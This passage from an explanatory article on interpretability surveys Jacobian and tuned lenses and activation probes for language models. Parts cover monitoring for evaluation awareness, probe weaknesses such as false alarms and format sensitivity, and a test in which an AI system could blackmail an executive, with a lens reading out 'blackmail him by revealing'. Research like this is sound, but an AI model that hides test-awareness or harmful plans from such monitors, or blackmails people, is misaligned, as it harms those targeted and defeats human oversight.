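where the constant $c_k$ makes the weights add up to $k$. A unit with weight 1 keeps its normal computation, a unit with weight 0 takes its value from the other prompt, and the rest get a mixture. Training then adjusts the scores so that the model still prefers the original answer. With scores of 2, 0 and −2, the weights are about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04 for a budget of 1, and 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29 for a budget of 2. Every unit's weight rises with the budget, so a single ranking works for circuits of every size.

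The method came first on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a public test of how well methods locate the parts of a model responsible for a task. It scored 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. However, the score is faithfulness averaged over circuit sizes, and a circuit that exactly reproduced the model's preference at every size would score about 1. A score of 5.6 means that the selected parts favour the correct answer far more strongly than the full model does, probably because the method leaves out parts that reduce the model's preference for that answer. This helps identify what promotes an answer but gives a one-sided account of the decision.

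The researchers acknowledge that this score has flaws and add a measure that rewards small circuits for preserving the model's choice. On that measure, their method beat Integrated Gradients or came close behind it, depending on whether the units were neurons, SAE latents or larger components. After one step of training, the method's learned scores are on average equivalent to a version of Integrated Gradients, and further training can correct that version's mistakes.

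Learned scores also apply to a whole dataset. They can show which neurons a model generally uses for subject-verb agreement, but a neuron that determined the model's output on one unusual sentence may rank near the bottom. RelP can score neurons for that sentence alone.

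## Reading a few strongly activated words from a middle layer

The methods so far require a researcher to train a dictionary or collect examples for every neuron before naming the concepts inside a model. Token readouts avoid that work by using the tokens in the model's vocabulary as labels. The model turns its last residual stream into a score for each token, and a researcher can try to do the same with an earlier one. For the question about the animal that spins webs, this might produce a short list with "spider" at the top. The list takes little work to produce, but it can only contain tokens, and its accuracy depends on how the researcher gets from a middle layer to the vocabulary.

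### Three routes from a middle layer to the vocabulary

The logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the model's final normalization and its unembedding matrix $W_U$ directly to the activation:

$$\text{logit lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

The logit lens shows the output the model would give if later layers added nothing. This assumption is reasonable near the end of the network, but an earlier layer may store a concept along a different direction from the one the unembedding matrix reads. Suppose the residual stream has two numbers, and the unembedding matrix scores "spider" by the first and "table" by the second. A middle layer stores "spider" in the second number, and later layers move it to the first. For the activation $(1, 3)$, the logit lens scores "table" at 3 and "spider" at 1, even though the 3 represents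 "spider".

The tuned lens corrects for such changes with a trained matrix $A_\ell$ and offset $b_\ell$ for each layer:

$$\text{tuned lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big)$$

Training adjusts both until the readout matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) tested the tuned lens on models with up to 20 billion parameters and found it more predictive and reliable than the logit lens.

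Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. (The title compares the model to a theory of consciousness, but the lens works the same whether or not the comparison holds.) A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives. Here, each entry is the rate at which one number in the final layer's residual stream changes as one number in the middle layer's stream changes. The J-lens uses the average of many such matrices:

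$$J_\ell = \underset{\text{texts},\; t' \ge t}{\text{mean}}\;\, \frac{\partial h_L(t')}{\partial h_\ell(t)}, \qquad \text{J-lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Here $L$ is the final layer, $t$ is the position of the activation, and $t'$ is the same position or a later one. In the two-number example, the later layers might swap the two numbers and halve the one that was originally first. Then $J_\ell h_\ell = (3, 0.5)$, and "spider" ranks first.

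If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, the formula becomes the logit lens. The logit lens is therefore the J-lens you get by assuming that the later layers don't change the vector.

Each token also has its own direction in the middle layer. The final normalization divides all scores by the same number, which can't change their order. As *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) sets out, the ranking depends only on the dot product of $h_\ell$ with

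$$d_\ell(w) = J_\ell^\top\, \Gamma^\top u_w$$

where $u_w$ is token $w$'s row of the unembedding matrix and $\Gamma$ holds the normalization's fixed multipliers. Researchers can use these directions to change a concept as well as to read it.

### Why an averaged derivative differs from a fitted regression

The tuned lens and the J-lens both replace the remaining layers with a linear map, yet they often give different words. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda explains why in *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, written at Anthropic's request. The tuned lens uses regression to find what usually appears in the final layer when a concept is present in the middle one, including anything the model later works out from that concept. The J-lens uses a derivative, which measures the effect of an increase in the concept too small to set off further reasoning.

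For example, suppose the strength of "spider" is always either 0 or 1. Later layers add this strength to the score for "spider", and they add 5 to the score for "eight" whenever the strength exceeds 0.5. A regression gives a slope of 1 for "spider" and 5 for "eight", so its top word is "eight". A tiny increase from 0 or 1 doesn't cross the threshold, so the averaged derivative is 1 for "spider" and 0 for "eight", and the lens's top word is "spider".

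This difference depends on how the activations are distributed. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, use a result from statistics called Stein's lemma to show that the two slopes are equal if the activations follow a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial h}\right] = \text{Cov}\big(f(h), h\big)\,\text{Cov}(h)^{-1}$$

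Here $f$ is what the later layers compute, and the right-hand side is the regression slope. If the strength of "spider" followed a bell curve with the same mean (0.5) and spread (0.5) as before, a few activations would lie at the switch, where the derivative is very large. Both methods would then give "eight" a slope of about 4.

Yan and colleagues treat the J-lens as an approximation to the best linear prediction and count any gap between the two as error. Nanda considers the gap useful because it lets the lens show an intermediate step instead of the answer. The comparisons with the tuned lens favour Nanda's view, at least in the middle layers.

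The J-lens also differs from the tuned lens by including effects on tokens beyond the next one. Nanda thinks this explains most of its measured advantage over the logit lens, since versions restricted to the current position did only slightly better than the logit lens. Averaging over later positions favours lasting effects. A direction that raises a token's score by 1 at each of the next four positions has an average effect of 1, while one whose effect alternates between +1 and −1 has an average effect of zero. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) generalizes this to a family of lenses that pick out effects with other patterns across positions.

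One weakness of derivatives is that they include responses to changes that never happen in practice. If a model's activations all lay on a flat sheet within a larger space, its response to a step off the sheet would still affect $J_\ell$. Two models could therefore behave identically on all ordinary text but have different lenses. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) makes this point and proposes restricting the derivatives to directions in which the activations vary.

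### Fitting the lens

To fit a J-lens, a researcher:

1. collects ordinary text, such as the 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens that Gurnee and colleagues took from a source resembling Claude's training data;
2. runs the model on a sequence and saves the residual stream at every layer and position;
3. chooses a target layer, picks one of the $d$ numbers in its residual stream, sets the gradient for that number to 1 at every position, and runs a backward pass;
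4. averages the resulting gradients over positions, which gives one row of $J_\ell$ for every layer at once;
5. repeats steps 3 and 4 for the other $d - 1$ numbers;
6. repeats the process for the other sequences and averages the matrices.

The formula uses the final layer as the target, but for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues used the layer before it. The final layer specializes in adjusting the next-token prediction, and including it sometimes added noise to the readouts. They also tried holding the attention weights constant, as CP-LRP does, and this sometimes gave directions with a stronger effect on the output. Most other choices made little difference.

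Fitting the lens takes $d$ backward passes per sequence. Qwen 3.6 27B has a residual stream of 5,120 numbers, so 1,000 sequences would take 5.12 million backward passes, though software can run many of them together. But on Sonnet 4.5, a J-lens fitted to 10 sequences already recovered intermediate concepts better than the other two lenses did, and using up to 1,000 brought only modest gains. Nanda's review reports fitting one for a model with 397 billion parameters in about an hour on eight high-end graphics processors, using four sequences. Applying a fitted lens takes one matrix multiplication per layer.

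Choosing which positions to average may matter more than adding text. Yan and colleagues found that a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the total size of the Jacobians, and they kept only the pairs with the largest Jacobians. They then counted how many layer and position combinations had the known intermediate among the top ten tokens. In Qwen3-8B, keeping the top 20% of pairs raised the average count over six tasks from 18.7 to 22.1, but keeping only the top 1% lowered it to 16.5. None of these cut-offs helped with two-step factual questions.

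### Reading the words

The reader picks a layer and a token position, applies the lens and sorts the vocabulary by score. The best layers are usually in the middle or just after it. In Sonnet 4.5, readouts were informative from about 38% to 92% of the way through the network. *U-Space* (2026), which uses the J-lens to study uncertainty, reads every model at two-thirds of its depth.

*J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, compares the J-lens and the logit lens on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model with 34 layers. The prompt was "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the J-lens, "spiders" appeared at layer 21 and ranked first at layers 22 to 24, then words such as "legs" and "claws" replaced it at the top at layer 25. With the logit lens, "spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26, and "eight" followed at layer 29.

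Reading several layers can also show the order of the steps. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the token 21 reached the top of the list at about 71% of the model's depth. The token 42 followed about eight percentage points later, and the answer, 49, reached the top only in the last layers.

A ranked list often contains near-duplicates, because tokens with similar meanings have similar directions. Suppose "spider" points along $(1, 0)$, "spiders" along $(0.96, 0.28)$ and "legs" along $(0, 1)$, and the activation is $(3, 2)$. The scores are 3.44 for "spiders", 3 for "spider" and 2 for "legs", so the top two words name the same animal.

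Sparse decomposition gives a less repetitive list. It searches for a few token directions that add up to the activation, using only positive strengths. In the example, it starts with "spiders" and subtracts that direction at its score of 3.44. Against the remainder, "Spider" scores −0.30 and "legs" scores 1.04, so it adds "legs" as the best match. It then adjusts both strengths, and 3.125 × "spiders" + 1.125 × "legs" gives exactly $(3, 2)$.

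But 3 × "spider" + 2 × "legs" also gives $(3, 2)$, so we can't tell from the decomposition which words or strengths the model used. Gurnee and colleagues generally allow up to 25 directions, and even those account for only a small part of a real activation. In *Gathered, Not Admitted*, Mazaheri (2026) found a correlation of only 0.24 between a concept's position in the ranked list and its strength in the decomposition. That strength was exactly zero for 90.9% of activations. A concept's absence from the decomposition is therefore weak evidence that it is absent from the model.

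### Six kinds of prompt with a known intermediate

Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on prompts where the model has to work out a concept that does not appear in the prompt and is not the next token. Each concept was a single token, and the researchers chose in advance which position to check for it.

| Kind of prompt | Unspoken intermediate | J-lens's lead over the logit lens |
|---|---|---|
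| Two-step fact | "Mars", on the way to the planet's colour | Modest |
| Association | Something a passage suggests without naming it | Modest |
| Multilingual | An English word such as "big", on the way to an answer in Chinese | Substantial |
| Order of operations | A partial result in a calculation | Substantial |
| Poetry | The rhyme planned for the next line | Substantial |
| Typo | The word the writer meant to type | Substantial |

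A lens recovered a concept at $k$ if the concept was among its top $k$ tokens at any layer. The researchers plotted the share of concepts recovered against $k$ on a logarithmic scale and used the area under the curve as the score. A lens that always ranked the concept first would score 1.

The J-lens performed best on all six kinds of prompt, and the tuned lens performed worst. On the two-step question, the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the model's depth onwards, with "Mars" lower on the list at some layers. The tuned lens recovered almost nothing on the association and poetry prompts, where the chosen position was a full stop or a line break and the next token carried little information.

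The scoring compares the three lenses fairly, but it is lenient. With 25 layers and $k = 10$, a concept has up to 250 places to appear. The researchers also knew which word to look for, while someone investigating an unexplained output would have to notice it among the others.

They also tested whether the model uses the directions that each lens finds. Removing the J-lens direction for the intermediate changed the model's output probabilities about twice as much on two-step questions as removing the logit or tuned lens direction. Swapping two concepts gives a more specific test. If $V$ is a matrix whose two columns are the directions for "spider" and "ant", the swap is

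$$c = V^{+} h, \qquad h_{\text{new}} = h + V\big(\text{swap}(c) - c\big)$$

where $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$ and $c$ holds the two strengths. If "spider" has strength 3 and "ant" has strength 0, the new activation has 0 and 3, and everything outside the two directions stays the same. This changed Sonnet 4.5's answer to the question about webs from 8 to 6.

On 50 two-step questions, replacing the intermediate with another of the same kind produced the answer that matched the replacement in 54% of cases on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps along logit lens or tuned lens directions succeeded less often on all three models.

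A swap could succeed for the wrong reason if the direction for "spider" already contained some of the direction for "8". Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers to check for this. Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect at layers about 17% earlier than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model first used the concept and then worked out the answer.

### The worst of the three at predicting the next token

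In one comparison, the researchers measured how well each lens matched the model's actual next-token probabilities. The tuned lens was best at every layer, as expected from its training. The J-lens was worst, behind even the logit lens through most of the network.

Gurnee and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because the J-lens is meant to show what the model is working with before it selects an output. The results on the six kinds of prompt support their view, since the lens that best predicted the next token was the worst at finding intermediates. But this also means that researchers can't judge the J-lens by how well it predicts the next token, which they could test on any text. To test whether it finds intermediates, they need prompts whose hidden steps are known in advance.

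In the last few layers, all three lenses agree because they all show the next token. Someone who reads only those layers therefore learns little that the output wouldn't reveal. For example, Sonnet 4.5 was told to think about citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence. Partway through the word "crookedly", the J-lens showed "orange" in the middle layers but only "edly", the rest of the word, in the last layers.

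### Noise in the early layers

In roughly the first third of the network, J-lens readouts are mostly uninterpretable. The model may not yet have formed concepts it could put into words, or the lens may miss them because a linear map poorly approximates the many remaining layers. Yan and colleagues found evidence for the second explanation in Qwen3-8B, where the errors from using a linear map and from non-Gaussian activations were both larger in earlier layers.

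Results from a variant called the R-lens also suggest that the J-lens misses readable concepts in some early layers. The R-lens averages gradients modified with the LRP rules for normalization and gated MLPs, according to *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a collection of fitted lenses for eight models. In *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026), it produced fewer irrelevant tokens than the J-lens and showed some intermediates at earlier layers. On a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, "Japan" appeared at layer 2 with the R-lens and at layer 14 with the J-lens. The smallest models tested didn't benefit.

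### Concepts with no single-token name

The J-lens has one direction per token, so it can't directly show a concept that takes several tokens to write. When a model detects a prompt injection, an attempt to slip it instructions inside other text, the lens shows "prompt" and "injection" as separate entries. "Photosynthesis" appears as "phot", and "blackmail" as "black", which a reader could easily mistake for the colour.

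The limit may also explain why some swaps fail. Gurnee and colleagues took 16 questions about countries, months, animals and number words, such as what the capital of France is, and swapped the subject for another of the same kind. The model gave the answer that matched the new subject in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Countries worked best and number words worst, and most failures occurred where the original concept was weak in the lens. The model may represent small numbers along directions that don't match their tokens, or it may calculate with them in some other way.

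The concepts the lens can show therefore depend on the model's vocabulary. Qwen's includes Chinese tokens that express a whole phrase, such as 什么意思 ("what meaning"), an idea that would have no single token in an English-only vocabulary. Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia found that this and similar tokens tended to appear in the lens on ambiguous text such as puns and crossword clues. Steering the model away from these tokens made it less likely to recognize a pun or continue a rhyme. The researchers call the finding preliminary, and the steering may have had this effect just by disrupting the model.

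Gurnee and colleagues propose a "template lens" for longer names. For each of about 12,700 common words, they had Claude write passages that lead up to the word and stop just before it. They averaged the activations at the end of those passages to get $\mu_w$, and calculated a direction for the word:

$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu)$$

Here $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the activations over all the passages, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that stabilizes the inverse. On 126 multi-step questions, the J-lens recovered intermediates with longer names less often, while the template lens did about equally well at every length. Swapping "Tchaikovsky" for "Beethoven" changed the model's answer for a composer's nationality from Russian to German, but swapping only the first tokens of their names could not do this.

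However, the template lens is closer to a regression than to a derivative, and like the tuned lens it sometimes shows the answer too early. It also needs a few hundred passages per word, and someone has to choose the words beforehand. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* describes a less demanding alternative, which represents a longer concept by combining J-lens directions for different forms of its name or for related concepts.

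An "oracle lens" avoids a fixed vocabulary by using one model trained to propose phrases and another trained to turn them into directions. In a test where an AI system had the chance to blackmail an executive, the lens produced "blackmail him by revealing" at a harmless-looking word in an email. Its phrases explain 31% of the variance in rescaled activations on average, but the method loses much of the J-lens's simplicity because it requires training two extra models.

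### Near misses and words that mislead

Even when a concept has a single-token name, the lens may also show related words. When Sonnet 4.5 counted the characters in a 40-character line, the lens showed "forty" along with 39, 41, 43, "fifty" and "thirty". After the single word "shark", it showed "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean", which doesn't establish that the model was thinking about submarines. A cautious reader would treat such a list as evidence for a general subject and look for the specific concept that best explains it.

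The lens also doesn't show how concepts relate to each other. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could appear whether the model represents spiders as having eight legs or is about to deny that they do. At some positions, the top tokens make no sense to a human reader, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know how often this reflects noise rather than a concept they failed to recognize.

A high rank doesn't show how much the model uses a concept, either. Mazaheri gave Qwen 3.6 27B passages in different languages, followed by one of several instructions. The language's name ranked higher in the lens when the instruction required the model to identify the language and look it up in a table than when the instruction didn't involve the language. The model was right 94% of the time in both cases. A classifier trained on the activations could still identify the language well above chance when the task didn't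 require it, so the information was present even when the lens showed it less clearly.

Mazaheri also changed individual components of the model and compared the effect on the concept's rank in the lens with the effect on the answer. For three components, the shifts in rank were within 12% of one another, but the effects on the answer differed by a factor of 7.4. The lens is therefore useful for choosing which concepts to test, but its ranking can't replace testing their effect on the answer.

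### What held up on other models

Most of the results above come from Claude models, whose internals outside researchers can't inspect. Nanda, Blank and Bhatia repeated many of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B after Anthropic gave them an early draft. They fitted a J-lens to 25 sequences of 128 tokens and skipped the first four tokens of each, where activations were unusually large. They had to write new prompts of all six kinds.

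| Kind of prompt | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Multilingual | Held for both reading and swapping |
| Typo | Held |
| Association | Low scores, but relevant words ranked highly |
| Two-step fact | Doubtful |
| Poetry | Failed |
| Arithmetic | Failed |

Nanda's review counts association as a success because the prompts allowed only one correct word, which made the test very hard. On two-step facts, swapping the intermediate seemed to work at first, but swapping the answer always worked better. The questions may have been too easy. If the directions for "France" and "Paris" share a general sense of Frenchness, swapping "France" also changes the answer directly, so the result is weak evidence about intermediate steps. Nanda suggests that experimental error or a weaker model could explain the failures on poetry and arithmetic.

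Two later papers add some support. Yan and colleagues recovered intermediates on all six kinds of prompt in the smaller Qwen3-8B, including poetry and order of operations. But they didn't compare the J-lens with the logit lens, and their test was easier because they counted a word wherever it appeared in the prompt. Mazaheri found that a concept ranked higher when the model had to infer it than when the prompt supplied a value to use instead. This held on all four models tested, from the Qwen, Phi, Llama and Gemma families.

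A replication on GPT-2 failed. The J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and at 22 of 23 layers in GPT-2 medium, with a near tie at the remaining layer. Fitting the J-lens to 150 sequences instead of 30 made almost no difference.

Much of this result doesn't conflict with the findings on Claude. The main test measured how highly each lens ranked the model's own next token, and the J-lens was the worst at that on Claude too. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2, which leaves less room for improvement. Very large activations at the start of a sequence seem to have distorted the average. Skipping the first 32 tokens improved the next token's typical rank in the early layers from about 8,300 to about 400, still far behind the logit lens.

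The replication also tested how well each lens predicted the next five tokens. The J-lens did worse at every distance, and in the medium model its disadvantage was larger for tokens further ahead. This failure is harder to explain away, because averaging over later positions should help the J-lens predict later tokens. GPT-2 may be too small to keep many concepts ready for later use. The replication didn't test whether the J-lens can find unspoken intermediates in a model of that size.

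I would test the lens on each new model rather than assume it works there because it works on Claude. Fitting one to 10 or 25 sequences takes little compute. A few dozen questions are enough for a first check, provided that the intermediate steps are known and the model can answer without writing out its reasoning. I would run the same check on the logit lens, since it may be all that is needed on some models.

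## Scoring one chosen concept at each token with a trained probe

A token readout shows the highest-ranked words, which may not include the concept a researcher cares about. A trained probe scores one chosen concept at every token. It needs little compute, but someone has to label examples. The probe also learns whatever separates the positive examples from the negative ones, so if every training passage about spiders also mentions webs, a "spider" probe may detect webs rather than spiders.

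### Training the classifier

To train a probe, a researcher:

1. defines the concept clearly enough that two people would usually label a text the same way;
2. collects examples with and without the concept, matched in length, format and subject;
3. runs the model on them and saves the residual stream at several layers;
4. picks the token positions to train on, such as the last token of each text or every token in a labelled phrase;
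5. fits a logistic regression at each layer and keeps the layer that works best on held-out examples;
6. uses held-out examples to set a threshold, above which a score counts as a detection;
7. runs the probe on a new text and reads the score at each token.

The score $s_t$ and probability $p_t$ at token $t$ are

$$s_t = w^\top h_t + b, \qquad p_t = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s_t}}$$

where $w$ is a direction in the residual stream and $b$ is an offset. Training adjusts both to reduce the loss $-y\log p_t - (1-y)\log(1-p_t)$, where the label $y$ is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if not. For example, with $w = (1, 0.5)$, $b = -2$ and an activation of $(3, 2)$, the score is 3 + 1 − 2 = 2 and the probability is 0.88. The loss is 0.13 if the concept really is present and 2.13 if it isn't.

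A simpler way to get $w$ is to subtract the average activation of the negative examples from that of the positive ones. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) did this at all 80 layers of a model for six datasets, then kept the best layer for each dataset.

Preparing a probe's training examples usually takes more care than fitting the probe. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B to detect conversations that could lead to serious harm. GPT-4o wrote the training examples, and the researchers removed those that were ambiguous or that a simple word-counting classifier could identify from words such as "minor" or "trivial". If they had kept the latter, a probe could have scored well by detecting those words.

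### Turning token scores into one verdict

A researcher can use the token scores directly to locate a concept in a text, but has to combine (pool) them to decide whether the whole text contains it. For example, a five-token text might have scores of −2, −2, 4, −2 and −1, where a score above 0 counts as a detection.

| Pooling | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | $s_n$ | −1 |
| Mean | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_t s_t$ | −0.6 |
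| Maximum | $\max_t s_t$ | 4 |
| Attention | $\sum_t \alpha_t s_t$, with $\alpha = \text{softmax}(q^\top h_t)$ | 1.98 |

Attention pooling learns a second vector, $q$, which determines how much each token counts. In the example, if $q^\top h_t$ is 2 at the third token and 0 elsewhere, the third token gets a weight of 0.65 and the others get 0.09 each. The probe then detects the concept with the maximum or attention pooling, but not with the last token or the mean.

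The best way to combine information across tokens depends on the concept. McKenzie and colleagues got their best results with methods that use every token, including attention pooling and the mean, and consistently poor results with the last token. They suggest that judging the stakes often requires the whole conversation. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) scored text for environmental, social and governance content, and found that the last token worked best for the environmental task and the maximum for the other two. That study took the maximum of each activation dimension across all tokens before applying a classifier, so the classifier's input can mix values from different tokens. Averaging avoids this problem because a linear probe gives the same result whether one averages the activations or the scores. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours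 in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that scoring every token before averaging also produces a heatmap.

A probe should be trained on the same token positions it will score. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) fitted directions at the last token, then applied them to every token and took the maximum score. The maximum gave worse results than the last token's score alone in every case. The study didn't fit directions on all tokens, so the maximum may still work for a probe trained that way.

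Long texts also produce more false alarms. If each token has an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm and the probe takes the maximum score, a 20-token question has a 2% chance of being wrongly flagged, and a 1,000-token answer has a 63% chance. The threshold therefore has to be set using texts about as long as those the probe will read. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and found that attention pooling flagged too many harmless long prompts. Methods that take a maximum did better, including one that uses the highest weighted average over any window of ten tokens.

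### When the concept is rare

A probe with a low false-alarm rate can still be wrong most of the time it flags a token if the concept is rare. For example, if a concept occurs at 0.2% of 100,000 token positions, a probe that detects 90% of those cases with a false-alarm rate of 1% will flag 180 positions correctly and 998 incorrectly.

| | Concept present | Concept absent |
|---|---|---|
| Positions | 200 | 99,800 |
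| Flagged by the probe | 180 | 998 |

Only 180 of the 1,178 flagged positions contain the concept, so precision is 15.3%. In general, if the concept occurs at a share $\pi$ of positions, the probe detects a share $r$ of those, and its false-alarm rate is $f$,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

To reach 90% precision at the same detection rate, the probe could make only 20 false alarms, a rate of 0.02%. Measuring a rate this low takes a lot of data, since 10,000 negative positions would produce only about two false alarms on average.

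Some common ways of setting a threshold don't account for how rare the concept is. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) chose the threshold that maximized Youden's J, which is the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. In the example, J is 0.89. A lower threshold that detected 95% of cases with 3% false alarms would raise J to 0.92 but reduce precision to 6%.

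A slower second check by a language model can help. If the model reviewed the 1,178 flagged positions, kept 95% of the true detections and rejected 95% of the false alarms, precision would rise to 77%. Kramár and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash only for cases where their probe was uncertain. When they sent it 8% of cases, the combination made fewer errors than either the probe or Gemini alone, though the error bars were wide. McKenzie and colleagues also recommend probes as a first filter, since their best probe detected only 43% of high-stakes cases at a 1% false-alarm rate, while the best language-model monitor detected 55%.

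### Detecting made-up names as a model writes

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag entities (names, dates and citations) that a model had made up. They had models write long, detailed answers, then had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web and label each entity as supported or not. Every token in an entity received that entity's label.

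Such labels can cover more than the error. In "born in 2002", for example, only the final digits may be wrong. The researchers therefore combined a loss for each token with a loss for the highest-scoring token in each entity, and shifted the weight from the first to the second during training. By the end, a probe could achieve a low loss by giving just one token of a made-up entity a high score.

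They tested a linear probe and a LoRA probe, which also trains small additions to the model's weights. They compared these with token entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many next tokens, and semantic entropy, which is high when repeated answers differ in meaning. The first number in each cell is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen made-up entity scores higher than a randomly chosen supported one. The second is the share of made-up entities detected at a 10% false-alarm rate. All results are for Llama 3.3 70B.

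| Method | LongFact (long answers) | HealthBench (long medical answers) | TriviaQA (short answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.71 / 30% | 0.65 / 24% | 0.84 / 55% |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 / 39% | 0.60 / 26% | 0.81 / 55% |
| Linear probe | 0.87 / 65% | 0.87 / 65% | 0.95 / 86% |
| LoRA probe | 0.90 / 72% | 0.91 / 71% | 0.98 / 95% |

The probes' advantage on long answers is large, and it held on medical questions that weren't in the training data. But on short answers from the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, token entropy scored 0.94 and the linear probe 0.92. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) reports further gains from replacing the linear probe with a small neural network.

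Even the best probe isn't reliable enough for most uses. If 20% of the entities in long answers were made up, about 38% of the linear probe's flags at this threshold would be wrong. Obeso and colleagues also tried having the model say "I don't know" whenever a score crossed a threshold, but reducing errors by a useful amount also removed about half of the correct answers. Some apparent mistakes may come from the labels. In a test with planted errors, the labelling system found 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

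A probe on one model also detected made-up entities in other models' answers nearly as well as a probe on the model that wrote them, with AUCs typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of each other. A high score therefore isn't good evidence that the writing model had private information that it was making something up. The probe may be responding to how plausible the text is to any model that processes it.

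### Using a lens vector as a probe

The directions of the Jacobian lens can score a chosen concept without labelled examples. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues measured evaluation awareness, which is whether a model represents its situation as a test. Their score compares two words, "fictional" and "simulation", with 100 unrelated control words such as "recipe" and "guitar":

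$$s = \underset{\text{layers}}{\text{mean}}\Big[\underset{\text{2 words}}{\text{mean}}\,\log p_\ell(w) \;-\; \underset{\text{100 controls}}{\text{mean}}\,\log p_\ell(c)\Big]$$

Here $p_\ell$ is the probability the lens gives a word at layer $\ell$. Subtracting the control words cancels the softmax's normalizing constant, so the score at each layer is the dot product of the activation with a fixed direction, divided by the activation's scale. This is close to a linear probe, except that the researchers chose the direction by picking words.

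They compared the score with a natural-language autoencoder (NLA), a model trained to describe an activation in prose. A language model read the NLA's descriptions at the start of about 94,000 turns by Claude Opus 4.6 and flagged 198 where the description showed an awareness of being tested that the output didn't mention. The two-word score separated those 198 positions from 594 unflagged ones with an AUC of 0.853.

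Precision, unlike the AUC, depends on how rare the flagged positions are. Suppose a threshold detected half of them with a 7% false-alarm rate, which is plausible for this AUC. In the test sample, where a quarter of positions were flagged, precision would be about 70%. In the full set, where only 0.2% were flagged, there would be 99 correct detections and about 6,600 false alarms, so precision would be 1.5%. The AUC also measures agreement between two methods that could both be wrong, because the flags aren't ground truth.

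Other tests suggest the score does track something about evaluations. It rose on all six test suites when the researchers steered the model towards treating the conversation as a test, and fell on all 11 suites where they rewrote the prompts to look more like real use. But only 10 of 16 evaluations scored higher than ordinary Claude.ai conversations. The word "fictional" could also score highly during a real discussion of novels. Gurnee and colleagues present the score as a proof of concept and suggest adding more words and a language model to filter out such cases.

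### Probes that learn the format of the examples

Probes for evaluation awareness are usually trained on benchmark questions and ordinary user requests, which differ in much more than whether they are tests. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained a probe for Llama 3.1 8B on these two kinds of prompt, matched for length. It distinguished them almost perfectly. Devbunova then tested it on ordinary requests rewritten as benchmark questions, and on test items from a dialogue dataset written as casual conversation.

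| Prompts classified as evaluation | Usual training | Training on all four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Conversational test items | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The first probe had learned the benchmark's format, such as multiple-choice options, rather than its style, since rewriting ordinary requests in a formal academic tone had almost no effect on its scores. A second probe, trained on all four kinds of prompt, largely fixed the problem. However, it was tested on the same kinds of prompt, so it could have learned to recognize the four datasets. A stronger test would use a fifth kind of prompt.

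A probe's high score on one benchmark can be misleading. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used ten probes to predict whether a model would produce a particular marker. One reached an AUC of 0.931 on one benchmark, but its median AUC across four benchmarks was 0.485, slightly worse than chance. The best probe's median was 0.661.

### Sparse autoencoder latents as inputs

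Since latents are meant to represent separate concepts, a probe trained on a few of them might be less likely to learn an accidental pattern than one trained on the whole activation. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this on 113 yes-or-no classification datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). The tasks included recognizing front-page headlines and correct answers to science questions, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Most results are for the last token at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B.

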